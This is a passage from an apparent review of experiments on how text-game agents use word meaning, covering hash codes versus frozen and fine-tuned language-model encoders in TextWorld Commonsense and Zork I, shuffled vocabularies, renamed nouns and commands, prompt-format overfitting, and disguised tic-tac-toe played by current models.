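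In TWC, Gruppi and colleagues trained the agents for 100 episodes of at most 50 commands and repeated each training five times. On Zork I and the other Jericho games, they trained the agents for 100,000 steps, as in the 2021 experiment, with three runs each.

### Equal scores on familiar objects, unequal scores on new ones

The medium games give the paper's main result. Scores are normalized, so 1 means that every object ended up in its place.

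| Encoder | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | .58 | .15 |
| GloVe | .58 | .43 |
| ALBERT, frozen | .66 | .65 |
| RoBERTa, frozen | .70 | .53 |

On familiar objects, the hash agent did exactly as well as the agent with GloVe vectors, much as the two had matched in 2021. On new objects, it scored about a third as much. Testing only on familiar objects would have missed the benefit of word vectors.

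Word vectors can help an agent apply what it learned about one object to another. Suppose the value of a command is the inner product of a learned weight vector and the command's own vector, and training has just raised the value of "put brown cap on hat rack" by 1. If the two commands' vectors have the same length, the value of "put red beret on hat rack" rises by the cosine between them. A pretrained encoder might give them a cosine of 0.9, so most of the increase carries over to a hat the agent has never seen. The agent still has to learn from the reward that hats go on hat racks, but it doesn't have to learn this separately for every hat. With hash codes, the cosine is close to zero, so the value of the beret command barely rises.

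Hash and GloVe are level on familiar objects only in the medium games, however. The paper's appendix covers all three levels and two more frozen models, MPNet and XLNet:

| Encoder | Easy, familiar | Easy, new | Hard, familiar | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | .31 | .19 | .22 | .09 |
| GloVe | .83 | .50 | .35 | .26 |
| ALBERT, frozen | .96 | .64 | .41 | .16 |
| MPNet, frozen | .85 | .85 | .36 | .14 |
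| RoBERTa, frozen | .94 | .90 | .40 | .19 |
| XLNet, frozen | 1.00 | .64 | .37 | .17 |

On easy games the hash agent is far behind even when the objects are familiar. One likely reason is that the test games still differ from the training games. The room descriptions are arranged differently, so they get new codes, and only individual commands such as "put brown cap on hat rack" can recur with the same code. The 2021 experiment scored each agent on the same game it had trained on, where whole descriptions recur too. So the TWC results don't contradict the 2021 parity, but they show how much it depended on repeating one game.

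Gruppi and colleagues write that frozen language models do better throughout, on both familiar and new objects. But with new objects, all four frozen models scored lower than GloVe in the hard games, and XLNet scored no better than GloVe in the medium games (.42 against .43).

The better agents also differ by only a few objects. Five medium games contain 10 to 15 objects in total, so RoBERTa's lead of .12 over the hash agent on familiar objects amounts to one or two objects. All the agents were also slow. Frozen RoBERTa needed 38 commands on average for a medium game with familiar objects. According to IBM, people needed about 5 at this level and always got the maximum score.

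### What a random player scores

A score of .15 means little until one knows what an agent would get without any skill. Gruppi and colleagues don't include a random player, but Murugesan, Chaudhury and Talamadupula (2021), in *Eye of the Beholder*, tested one on TWC:

| Random player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | .52 | .49 | .49 |
| New objects | .51 | .54 | .31 |

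The hash agent scored .15 on new objects in medium games, which by this measure is much worse than chance. Its training had hurt its performance on these games.

This can happen because a trained agent has strong preferences, which are arbitrary when the codes are unknown. Take an object with five possible places, one of them right. An agent that keeps choosing the same place succeeds one time in five. A random player who makes five placements within the 50 commands has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding the right place at least once. TWC doesn't penalize wrong placements, so trying everything is a decent strategy. The hash agent therefore scores low both because it can't recognize the new objects and because it doesn't explore.

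Among the frozen models, only ALBERT clearly beats a random player in medium games with new objects, and RoBERTa's .53 is about the random score. No agent beats the random player in the hard games. The easy games with new objects are better evidence for outside knowledge, since all four frozen models beat the random player's .51 there, two of them by a wide margin.

The scores in this comparison come from different papers, though, and TWC scores vary a good deal between papers. In *Eye of the Beholder*, an agent that reads the text with GRUs scored .69 on medium games with new objects. *Case-based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues, 2021) reports .55 for a similar agent. If the random player's score shrank in the same proportion, it would be about .43. RoBERTa would then score above chance, but the hash agent would still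 score far below it.

Atzeni and colleagues also tested an agent that stores commands that led to points, adapts them to the objects at hand, and otherwise picks at random. In medium games, it scored .62 on familiar objects and .63 on new ones, close to frozen ALBERT's .66 and .65. The agent does use outside knowledge, because its memory relies on the language model BERT to compare situations. But a good score on new objects evidently doesn't require a trained policy that understands the whole scene.

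The drop in score from familiar to new objects is harder to interpret than the differences between encoders on the same games. Murugesan and colleagues had BERT and GPT-2 choose commands by how well each one followed on from the observation. They didn't tune the models to the games, so neither set of objects was more familiar to them, yet BERT's score in medium games fell from .88 to .55 and GPT-2's from .70 to .38. The two sets of five games must therefore differ in some other way that affects a language model's score. Part of RoBERTa's drop from .70 to .53 may have the same cause. ALBERT's .65 and the hash agent's .15 can still be compared, because both come from the same games.

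### Machine paraphrases and synonyms

Because new objects change the task as well as the words, Gruppi and colleagues also tested the trained agents on the same games with reworded text. In one version, a paraphrasing program based on the language model BART rewrote the text. In the other, a program replaced individual words with synonyms or hypernyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Hypernyms are broader terms, such as "tool" for "hammer".

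The agent with frozen RoBERTa scored about as well on the reworded games as on the originals, in both TWC and Zork I. The fine-tuned agent's score fell with both kinds of rewording in Zork I. The hash agent scored no points in the reworded Zork I.

The hash agent fails on the reworded game because any changed string gets a new code. This would happen to any hash agent, however well it had learned the original game. The failure shows that the agent had only labels to go by, which was already certain from its design. It does not show whether labels are enough to learn Zork I. On that question, Gruppi and colleagues agree with the 2021 result, reporting that the agent without any semantic information learned to play properly.

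The contrast between the frozen and the fine-tuned agent is more informative, because both read the words and either could have handled the rewording. The frozen agent's success is consistent with its encoder placing a sentence and its paraphrase close together. But as with the human-written paraphrases of 2016, some of the success may come from words that the rewording didn't change. Measuring the overlap, for example with the BLEU score used in that test, would show how much the agent had to infer.

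Machine rewording can also change the meaning of the text. In WordNet, the first meaning of "case" is an instance or example, so a program that takes the first meaning would change "trophy case" in Zork I to "trophy instance". Replacing words with hypernyms can erase differences that matter, for example if two objects both become "tool". Such errors would lower an agent's score even if it understood every word. They make the frozen agent's result more impressive and the fine-tuned agent's decline harder to interpret.

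### "Bloody axe" and "kitchen"

Gruppi and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned agent's problems to semantic degeneration, their term for a language model losing relations between words that it learned in pretraining because training on the game's reward overwrites them. Nothing in the temporal-difference loss keeps "kitchen" close to other words for rooms, and if two unrelated terms both appear where the agent earns points, training can pull their vectors together.

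Their example comes from RoBERTa after fine-tuning on Zork I. In a map of word vectors, "bloody axe" has moved toward "kitchen" because the two terms occur in a rewarded sequence early in the game. "Egg" and "nest" have moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. An agent that plays only Zork I may not need to know that chickens lay eggs, but losing that relation could matter in another game or in a reworded Zork I.

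The map is weak evidence for this. It is a t-SNE plot, so its distances are no more reliable than those in the 2021 plots, and the positions before and after fine-tuning come from separate maps. The example also doesn't show that the moved vectors caused the lower scores.

The fine-tuned agents already did substantially worse than the frozen ones during training, on the original text. Their scores did not settle at a high level in TWC or Zork I, and frozen models also did better in Detective, Pentari, Inhumane and Enchanter. Losing the everyday meaning of words is a poor explanation for this, since the hash agent never had those meanings and still learned to play Zork I.

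### Stable codes or preserved meaning

The paper itself suggests a rival explanation, that a frozen encoder may help simply because it doesn't change. Gruppi and colleagues write that the biggest problem with fine-tuning is that the Q-network keeps receiving different vectors for the same observation as the language model changes. Yao and colleagues had also raised the problem of stability.

The hash encoder is perfectly stable but its codes have no meaning, so the hash agent's lower scores show that stability isn't all that matters. On new objects in medium games it scored .15, against .53 and .65 for the frozen agents, and on reworded text it failed completely. The GloVe agent's result supports the same conclusion. Its GRU presumably changes throughout training, so its vectors are less stable than hash codes, yet it scored .43 on the new objects.

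Stability seems to be the better explanation for how well agents learned the original game. The stable hash agent learned Zork I without any knowledge of words, while fine-tuned RoBERTa started with a great deal of knowledge and did not stabilize. Shifting vectors therefore probably account for much of the poor training, and something in the pretrained vectors accounts for the success with new words.

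The frozen encoder's advantage over the hash encoder may not come from meaning in the full sense. The hash encoder removes meaning, but it also removes any similarity between texts that share words, which a frozen transformer would partly preserve even if its vocabulary were scrambled. Testing a frozen transformer with random weights, which has learned no word meanings, would show how much of the benefit comes from shared words alone. To test whether fine-tuning destroys knowledge, one could freeze the fine-tuned encoder and train a new Q-network on top of it. If the new agent learned the original game well but still failed on paraphrases, instability would explain the poor training and lost knowledge would explain the poor transfer.

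Later work on related problems supports both halves of the explanation. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wolczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) identify forgetting of pretrained abilities as one cause of poor transfer. They argue that reinforcement learning makes this forgetting worse because a model's actions affect what it observes.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) compares ways of training a text encoder in a grid world described in words. The encoder helps estimate how much influence an agent has over what happens next, so the experiment doesn't repeat the one with text games. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of the encoder's weights, made training unstable. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, avoided the instability and improved the estimates. The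 paper recommends LoRA as the default but says that other settings, such as a different learning rate, might prevent the collapse under full fine-tuning.

That last possibility applies to Gruppi and colleagues' result too. Their comparison shows only that one way of fine-tuning went badly, not that rewards from a game ruin a language model in general. For instance, the small language model in Wang and colleagues' *EnvRL* learned household tasks from reward, with the help of two prediction tasks.

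An agent can also get outside knowledge from practice rather than its encoder. The agent in *STARLING* (2024) first trained on 75 games generated with the help of a large language model. It then scored higher in TWC and used fewer moves than an agent without that practice.

In all these agents, the language model only supplies vectors, and a separate network chooses the action. When the language model itself plays, reward training can make it depend on the wording of its instructions as well as that of the game. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem prompt overfitting.

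## Language models trained as game agents: shuffled vocabulary, invented nouns and reformatted prompts

From 2022 on, several groups trained pretrained language models to choose game actions directly. These agents start with a lot of knowledge about words, which DRRN never had, and altering the text can prevent them from using it.

### A shuffled vocabulary in VirtualHome

Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, trained GPT-2 to do chores in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished 3D homes. A typical goal is to put two apples in the fridge. The agent receives its goal and earlier actions as English sentences, and a list of the objects it can see. GPT-2 turns this input into a sequence of vectors, the program averages them, and a new output layer uses the average to pick a verb and an object.

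The agent learned by imitation rather than from reward. A planner with inside information about each home produced up to 20,000 demonstrations, and training minimized

L = −Σ ln π(a | g, h, o)

Here π is the probability the agent assigns to the planner's action *a*, given the goal *g*, the history *h* and the observation *o*. The agent therefore didn't have to discover anything by trial and error.

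The hardest test used new combinations of familiar objects. Training goals included plates and fridges, for example, but never putting a plate in the fridge. Li and colleagues trained three versions of the agent. The first received English. For the second, they shuffled GPT-2's whole vocabulary with a fixed random mapping, so that a fork on a table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". The third had numbers in place of words and untrained word vectors, but kept the rest of the pretrained network. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each version completed.

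| Demonstrations | English | Shuffled vocabulary | New word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
| 5,000 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| 10,000 | 58.2 | 55.8 | 54.6 |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 57.8 |

With 500 demonstrations, English was 3.6 points ahead of the shuffled vocabulary. With 20,000, it was 0.6 points behind, which is less than the spread between runs. English words may reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the lead is small and inconsistent. The version with new word vectors was 8 points behind both others at 1,000 demonstrations, so GPT-2's vectors may be a useful starting point even when they are assigned to the wrong words.

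Shuffling also left much of the information intact. The network received an object's state, such as whether it was open or clean, as a row of zeros and ones, and its position as coordinates. The output layer was new in every version, so the agent never had to produce a shuffled word. Because the mapping was the same everywhere, the token for "apple" in the goal still matched the token for "apple" in the list of visible objects.

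### Why shuffling cannot matter to a network with random word vectors

For an ordinary DRRN, one can calculate the average result of this test without running the test. The network keeps a table with one vector per token, and the program draws each vector independently from the same distribution before training.

Suppose it draws (0.3, −0.1) for "lamp" and (−0.2, 0.5) for "rug", and the shuffle swaps the two words. Wherever the game mentions a lamp, the agent now uses (−0.2, 0.5). An agent with English text would have done exactly the same if the program had drawn the two vectors the other way round, which was equally likely. Given the same random choices afterwards, the two agents learn the same Q-values, as English and coded tables did in the lamp game. If E is the table of starting vectors and E′ is the same table reordered by the shuffle, then

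score(shuffled text, E) = score(English text, E′)

The starting tables E and E′ are equally probable, so the average score over all starting tables is the same for both kinds of text. Single runs will differ, but no more than two runs on English do. The argument requires a fixed one-to-one mapping of tokens and a network that treats all tokens the same at the start.

This argument doesn't apply to hashing, which also removes the tokens that two texts share, so HASH could have scored much lower than DRRN. A shuffled vocabulary keeps the shared tokens and removes only the information the network had about them before training, and DRRN had none.

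The word vectors in a pretrained model are not interchangeable, because the later layers have adapted to their arrangement. Swapping the vectors for "apple" and "brought" gives the network input that no English sentence about apples would have given it. A shuffled vocabulary can therefore be informative about a pretrained model, but not about a network trained from scratch.

### Pretrained weights without the right words

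Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the network from random weights, with English text and 20,000 demonstrations. It completed 47.0 percent of the new tasks. By the symmetry argument, it would have averaged the same with a shuffled vocabulary, which gives all four combinations:

| | English | Shuffled vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Random weights | 47.0 | 47.0 (by symmetry) |

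Pretraining added 11.2 points with English and 11.8 points without English, so at this amount of training its benefit didn't depend on having the right words. Li and colleagues think the weights contain a general bias that helps with processing sequences. For instance, layers that have learned to find an earlier occurrence of the same token could help match the goal with the list of objects. This fits another of their results. When they averaged the goal, the history and the observation into single vectors, success on new tasks fell to 2.0 percent, although the agent still completed 74.0 percent of tasks like those in training.

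On those familiar tasks, the network with random weights did slightly better than the pretrained one (90.8 percent against 87.6). Pretraining helped only with new combinations, much as GloVe vectors helped in the medium TWC games only when the objects were new.

The equal scores show that the agent can relearn its words from demonstrations, not that GPT-2 ignores what words mean when it gets English. A household simulator uses a small part of the vocabulary, and 20,000 demonstrations give the network many chances to learn a new use for each token. An agent trained on English might well have failed completely on shuffled text, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

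When they froze the pretrained weights, success on new tasks fell from 58.2 to 17.0 percent. Gruppi and colleagues found the opposite for encoders inside a DRRN-style agent, where frozen models did better than fine-tuned ones. The training method may explain the difference, because the right answer for each situation stays fixed in imitation learning, while the targets in Q-learning move whenever the network changes.

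### Flan-T5 and DRRN in a room that changes every episode

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model on reward in BabyAI-Text, a text version of a grid world. The agent is in a room with colored keys, balls and boxes. A description tells it where they are, for example that a yellow box is two steps to the left and one step forward. It always has the same six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. It may have to go to an object, put one object next to another or unlock a door. The objects, their positions and the goal change in every episode.

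The agent is Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters that had already learned to follow written instructions. Its prompt contains the six commands, the goal, the last three observations and the two commands between them. There is no separate network for choosing. The model's own word probabilities determine how likely each command is:

P(a | prompt) = Π P(w_j | prompt, w_1 … w_{j−1})

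The product runs over the words w_j of the command (strictly, over its tokens). If the model gives "turn" a probability of 0.4, and then "left" a probability of 0.5, "turn left" gets 0.2. The program rescales the six results to add up to 1 and draws a command. Training uses PPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes successful commands more probable while limiting how much the model changes in one update. Because the model assigns a probability to each word, the wording of a command is part of its output, whereas the VirtualHome agent only picked entries in an output layer.

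Flan-T5 succeeded in 80 percent of episodes after 250,000 steps and in 90 percent after about 600,000. DRRN was still below 20 percent after 1.5 million steps. In the final test it succeeded in 14 percent of episodes, compared with 15 percent for random play. The room is different every time, so complete descriptions rarely recur and memorizing them helps little.

DRRN had only about a million parameters here, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of knowing language. Carta and colleagues include a better control with Flan-T5's architecture and pretrained word vectors, but random weights everywhere else and a new output layer. It also stayed below 20 percent, so size and good word vectors were not enough. In VirtualHome, putting the word vectors in the wrong places did no lasting harm as long as the other weights were pretrained. Both results suggest that most of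 the benefit of pretraining comes from the layers above the word vectors.

Carta and colleagues also ran a retraining test in which "turn left" made the agent turn right, and vice versa. Flan-T5 did worse at the very beginning, but then learned to go to objects about as fast as in the normal game. Training with reward can evidently overwrite the meanings of two words easily, and the agent's fast learning didn't depend on those words having their usual meanings.

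### Invented nouns, synonyms and French

Carta and colleagues then changed the game's wording and tested the trained agents without training them further. In one version, keys were called "dax", balls "xolo" and red things "faze". Another version kept the nouns but changed the commands: "go forward" became "move ahead" and "pick up" became "take". They also translated the game into French. The table gives the share of successful episodes, averaged over two training runs for each learning agent.

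| Test | Trained Flan-T5 | Untrained Flan-T5 | DRRN | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original words | .89 | .11 | .14 | .15 |
| Other real nouns, such as "chair" for "key" | .87 | .09 | .15 | .15 |
| Invented nouns and colors | .88 | .11 | .16 | .15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | .12 | .02 | .17 | .15 |
| Going to an object, in English | .81 | .27 | .31 | .30 |
| Going to an object, only commands in French | .15 | .26 | .33 | .30 |
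| Going to an object, all in French | .02 | .03 | .31 | .30 |

DRRN's scores hardly change from one version to the next because it had learned almost nothing about the game, so they are not evidence that it is robust to changes in wording.

Carta and colleagues write that invented words lowered Flan-T5's success rate by 13 percent, but the scores in their appendix fall from .89 to .88, or by about 1 percent. In a separate experiment, in which the agent only had to go to objects, its success rate fell from .82 to .74, or by about 10 percent. The agent handled the invented words well by any of these figures. The success rate of an agent trained to imitate the game's built-in expert fell a little more, from .73 to .63.

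Most tasks in BabyAI-Text only require the agent to match a noun. If the goal is to go to the faze dax, and the description mentions a faze dax two steps to the left, the agent can find the same two words in both places and use the direction next to them. The nouns work as labels here, but the agent still has to use the English words around them properly, such as "left", "steps" and "go to". The meaning of a noun would matter for opening a locked door, since someone who knows what a key is will look for one. But the agent hadn't learned to open doors reliably even with the original words, so changing the nouns could not lower its performance much on that task.

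Replacing the commands with synonyms cut the success rate by 87 percent. Carta and colleagues had prompted Flan-T5 to judge whether each synonym meant the same as the original command, and they kept only the pairs for which the output was yes. The pretrained model could thus connect "go forward" with "move ahead" when prompted. Training on reward taught it to use "go forward" at the right moments, but hardly any of this carried over to "move ahead". The evidence for any transfer is weak, because the success rate with synonyms, .12, was no better than random play. Carta and colleagues infer some transfer because the untrained model scored even lower.

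Part of the drop may come from the way the agent scores commands. The probability of a command is the product of its word probabilities, which puts long commands at a disadvantage. If every word had a probability of 0.5, "move ahead" would get 0.25 and "take" would get 0.5. Training can correct this for the original names, but not for names the agent has never used. An agent that keeps trying to take things it hasn't reached would do worse than one that wanders at random. Aissi and colleagues, including Carta, later corrected for length by taking the geometric mean of the word probabilities.

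The trained agent scored .02 on the French test, far below the .30 of random play. Untrained Flan-T5 scored .03 on the same test, so the problem was there before training. When only the commands were in French, the untrained model scored .26 and the trained one .15. Practice with English commands seems to have made the agent worse at using French ones.

### The same information in a different layout

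Aissi and colleagues kept the nouns and commands and changed only how the prompt presented them. They used BabyAI-Text and the medium TWC games, in which the agent tidies a house. The first prompt format lists the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on labeled lines, in that order. The second puts the same parts in a different order, the third marks each part with tags, and the fourth is running prose. The agents trained on the first format with PPO for 500,000 steps and then played with all four formats.

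Two Flan-T5 models, with 78 and 780 million parameters, succeeded in more than 90 percent of the TWC games with the format from training. With prose, success fell by over 30 percent. In BabyAI-Text, the format with tags caused a drop of about the same size. Larger models had the same problem in TWC:

| Model | Labeled lines (used in training) | Reordered | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | .93 | .89 | .84 | .74 |
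| Llama, 7 billion parameters | .90 | .72 | .75 | .79 |

Llama's scores fell most when the prompt was reordered with nearly every word unchanged. The prose version is a less pure test because, in TWC, it adds an introduction with instructions to put misplaced things where they belong. These instructions should make the game easier, so they probably didn't cause the drop in scores.

Aissi and colleagues conclude from this prompt overfitting that the training made only superficial changes to the models. The problem looks milder in the averages. Over all four formats, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 averaged .38 in TWC without training and .83 after training on one format. In BabyAI-Text, its average rose from .41 to .63. The model kept most of what it learned in TWC when the format changed, in contrast to the complete failure with synonyms for commands.

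To find out why the format mattered, Aissi and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for different prompts in TWC. The average cosine similarity was above .99 for different situations in the same format, but only .38 to .54, depending on the model, for the same situation in different formats. They infer that the models represent the format more than the content. The figures were almost the same before the training on reward, so that training didn't cause the pattern. An agent whose vectors are this similar still wins over 90 percent of its games in the familiar format, so the small differences between the vectors must contain the information it needs.

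They also used integrated gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the choice of command. This method tracks how the output changes as the input moves in steps from a neutral baseline to the real prompt. In the smallest Flan-T5 before training, the inventory counted most when the prompt was reordered, while the possible actions counted most with labeled lines or tags, two formats that share the same order. After training on labeled lines, the goal counted for more than the possible actions in that format, but the weights still varied between formats. The agent had apparently learned which part of the prompt to use in one layout, but not to use the same part wherever it appeared.

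### Bringing the formats together

One remedy is to train on all four formats. Aissi and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which acts directly on the model's vectors. Only the labeled lines are used to play for reward. The other formats enter through an extra term,

L_c = max(0, D_same − D_diff + 1)

where D_same is the squared distance between the vectors of one situation in two formats, and D_diff is the squared distance between the vectors of two different situations. If D_same is 4 and D_diff is 1, the loss is 4. It reaches zero once different situations are farther apart than two versions of the same one, by a margin of at least 1. The table gives the average success over the four formats.

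| Game and size of Flan-T5 | Trained on one format | Trained on all four | One format plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWC, 78 million | .80 | .88 | .94 |
| TWC, 780 million | .83 | .87 | .89 |
| BabyAI-Text, 78 million | .38 | .49 | .52 |
| BabyAI-Text, 780 million | .63 | .85 | .82 |

Most of the differences between the two remedies are small, and in the last row training on all four formats did better. Clearer evidence for the contrastive loss comes from a fifth format, which has new section names in a different order and which neither kind of agent had trained on. On this format in TWC, the small Flan-T5 scored .92 with the contrastive loss and .77 after training on all four formats. The larger Flan-T5 scored .86 against .80, and GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored .76 against .66.

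The contrastive loss also improved accuracy on a task the model had not been trained to do, counting the objects in a place after a described series of moves. Accuracy was 13 percent after training on one format, 25 percent after training on four and 52 percent with the contrastive loss. Representing a situation the same way in every format may make it easier to apply what the model has learned to other tasks.

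### Words that vary and words that stay the same

In the same training run, Flan-T5 became flexible about nouns but rigid about commands, probably because the goals changed between episodes while the six commands and the prompt layout stayed the same. A policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) tied to "red ball" is no use when the goal is a green key, so training favors a policy that works with whatever words the goal contains. But a policy that depends on the exact words "go forward" gets as much reward as one that would also work with "move ahead", so training doesn't push the agent toward the more general policy.

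Aissi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because changing the prompt format did less damage after training on varied formats. But the commands in BabyAI-Text may also be harder to replace than the nouns because the agent has to know what the commands do, while it only has to match the nouns. Training an agent on changing command names would separate these two explanations, and some work from 2026 comes close to doing so.

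### Renamed commands in 2026

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested language models that had learned by imitating recordings of stronger models. (This is Weizheng Gu, not the Gu who extended DRRN.) They replaced the names of actions with synonyms or with meaningless symbols. Carta's agents got only a list of new names, but here the prompt explained what each action did. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model, before and after imitation training:

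| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ALFWorld | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| WebShop (online store) | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

In ALFWorld, training raised the score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by more than 10 with either kind of new name. In WebShop, training improved the score by a very large amount, and nearly all of that improvement remained with the new names. Imitation can therefore also make an agent dependent on the original names, but it doesn't always. Another model, AgentLM-7B, which was trained on different recordings, fell from 55.2 to 1.3 in WebShop when synonyms replaced the original names.

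Trained agents often kept using the old names. One went on issuing "click" after the store had replied that only "find" and "press" were valid. To measure this habit, Weizheng Gu and colleagues built versions in which the old and the new name both work. For each task they calculate

(uses of the old name + 1) / (uses of the new name + 1)

and take the geometric mean over all tasks. A task with nine uses of the old name and one of the new gives 10/2 = 5, and a value of 1 means no preference. AgentLM-13B scored 15.5 in ALFWorld, so it used the old names almost exclusively. In WebShop it scored 1.00, although renaming the actions there had ruined the AgentLM models' scores. An agent can apparently show no preference while both names work and still fail when the old one is gone. The measure also gives 1 for an agent that uses neither name, so it isn't safe to read without the scores.

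Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, varied the names during training. In their test, AgentLM-7B scored 78.9 in WebShop with "search" and "click", and 5.5 with "find" and "press". They then trained it further with neutral identifiers in place of the names. The same situation appeared under two sets of identifiers, and an extra loss penalized any difference between the resulting choices:

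D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here *q* is the agent's probability for each action under one set of names, and *p* is its probability for the matching action under the other. If the agent searches with probability 0.8 and clicks with probability 0.2 under the first set, but those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 under the second, the loss is about 0.38. The loss is zero when the probabilities agree.

After this training, the agent scored 76.0 with "find" and "press". These words have a function, unlike nouns that the agent only has to match, so the result supports the idea that agents become flexible about whatever varies in training. It isn't conclusive, because the agent also had descriptions of the actions. The original AgentLM-7B scored 75.7 when a program replaced the names with neutral identifiers and translated its answers back, so unfamiliar names alone can't explain why it failed with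 the synonyms.

Tajdini and colleagues ran a similar experiment using reward training on models that answer requests by calling software tools. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy with unchanged tools from 63.7 to 73.3 percent. Its accuracy with altered tool lists or requests averaged only 40.6 percent after training, and the gap between the two grew by about 3 points. Using neutral names at test time raised that average to 49.5 percent, training on varied tool lists raised it to 54.2 percent, and the consistency loss raised it to 56.1 percent. For Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, ordinary reward training narrowed the gap slightly, from 10.2 to 8.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

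The WebShop agent still could not handle misleading names. When "search" and "click" were swapped, it scored zero both before and after the extra training. Flan-T5 coped with swapped "turn left" and "turn right" commands in BabyAI-Text, but they were swapped from the start of training, and the agent could learn from the reward every time it turned the wrong way.

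## Renamed games given to current language models

The agents in the earlier experiments all trained on a game, or on recordings of one, before researchers scored them. General-purpose language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT can play from the text alone, without practicing first, which changes what a renaming test measures. Unlike DRRN, these models know a great deal about words before their first move, and their training data may include a walkthrough of the game.

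If a language model scores lower when "lamp" is renamed "dax", it may no longer be able to use what it knows about lamps, it may no longer recognize a game it could partly recall, or it may have trouble keeping track of the new word. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on these explanations, though none uses a classic text game.

### Zork I under its own name

In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) gave the ordinary Zork I to Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The models wrote their own commands without a list of valid actions. One prompt told them little more than that they were playing Zork, and the other added advice from the original manual. Each model played five games with each prompt, and a game ended when the model died, gave up or had used 500 moves.

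The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of the 350 points. The average score was below 35 points, or 10 percent. Neither the manual nor extra reasoning before each move made a noticeable difference. ChatGPT often repeated itself, for example by going back to open a mailbox it had already emptied.

HASH averaged 35.5 points, so the language models did no better on average than an agent that used words only as labels. But HASH had the valid-action list and far more practice, while the language models were on or near their first attempt. All of these models now have stronger successors, so the scores reflect language models as of early 2026.

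Gerrits also found some sign that Claude recalled the game. In a maze of identical passages, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the maze in Zork I "has a specific solution", then proposed dropping items to mark the path or trying the directions systematically. The model evidently had some information about the maze, but not the route. A model that could recite a full walkthrough would have scored far more than 75 points. Dropping items is a standard way to map such mazes, so Claude could have got the idea from general knowledge of text games. In one run, it dropped its lantern as a marker and later had no light.

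When given the list of valid actions, language models are competitive with agents trained on reward. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares both kinds of agent on ten Jericho games by the highest score each method found. Its own method, which uses a language model, came first on three games and second on five. These were again the original games, as are those in *TextQuests*, which Phan and colleagues run through Jericho.

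A search of the preprint server arXiv found no test in which a 2026 language model plays a hashed or renamed version of Zork I or any other Jericho game, though one may exist elsewhere. The evidence on renaming so far comes from other kinds of games.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

The most direct evidence on recall comes from Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. They disguised tic-tac-toe, which is in every language model's training data, and counted how often the models recognized it.

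There were four disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. The mildest leaves out the game's name and uses B and W instead of X and O. In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is still tic-tac-toe, because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square (rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8) whose eight lines are the only sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15. The third version adds 5 to every number, so the winning sets add up to 30. The fourth presents the number game as a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

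Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The first number in each cell is the percentage of moves that a perfect player could also have made, leaving out positions where every move is equally good. The second is the percentage of reasoning summaries that name tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Original | B and W | Numbers to 15 | Numbers to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
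| GPT-5 nano | 88 | 87 / 83 | 89 / 93 | 79 / 42 | 84 / 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96 | 95 / 100 | 99 / 92 | 99 / 26 | 70 / 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90 | 89 / 94 | 90 / 95 | 78 / 54 | 84 / 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 92 / 36 | 97 / 59 | 97 / 58 | 95 / 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 83 | 100 / 41 | 100 / 76 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 63 | 72 / 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 97 / 49 | 100 / 58 | 100 / 44 | 99 / 71 |
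| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 83 | 100 / 98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96 | 98 / 42 | 100 / 91 | 94 / 28 | 96 / 76 |

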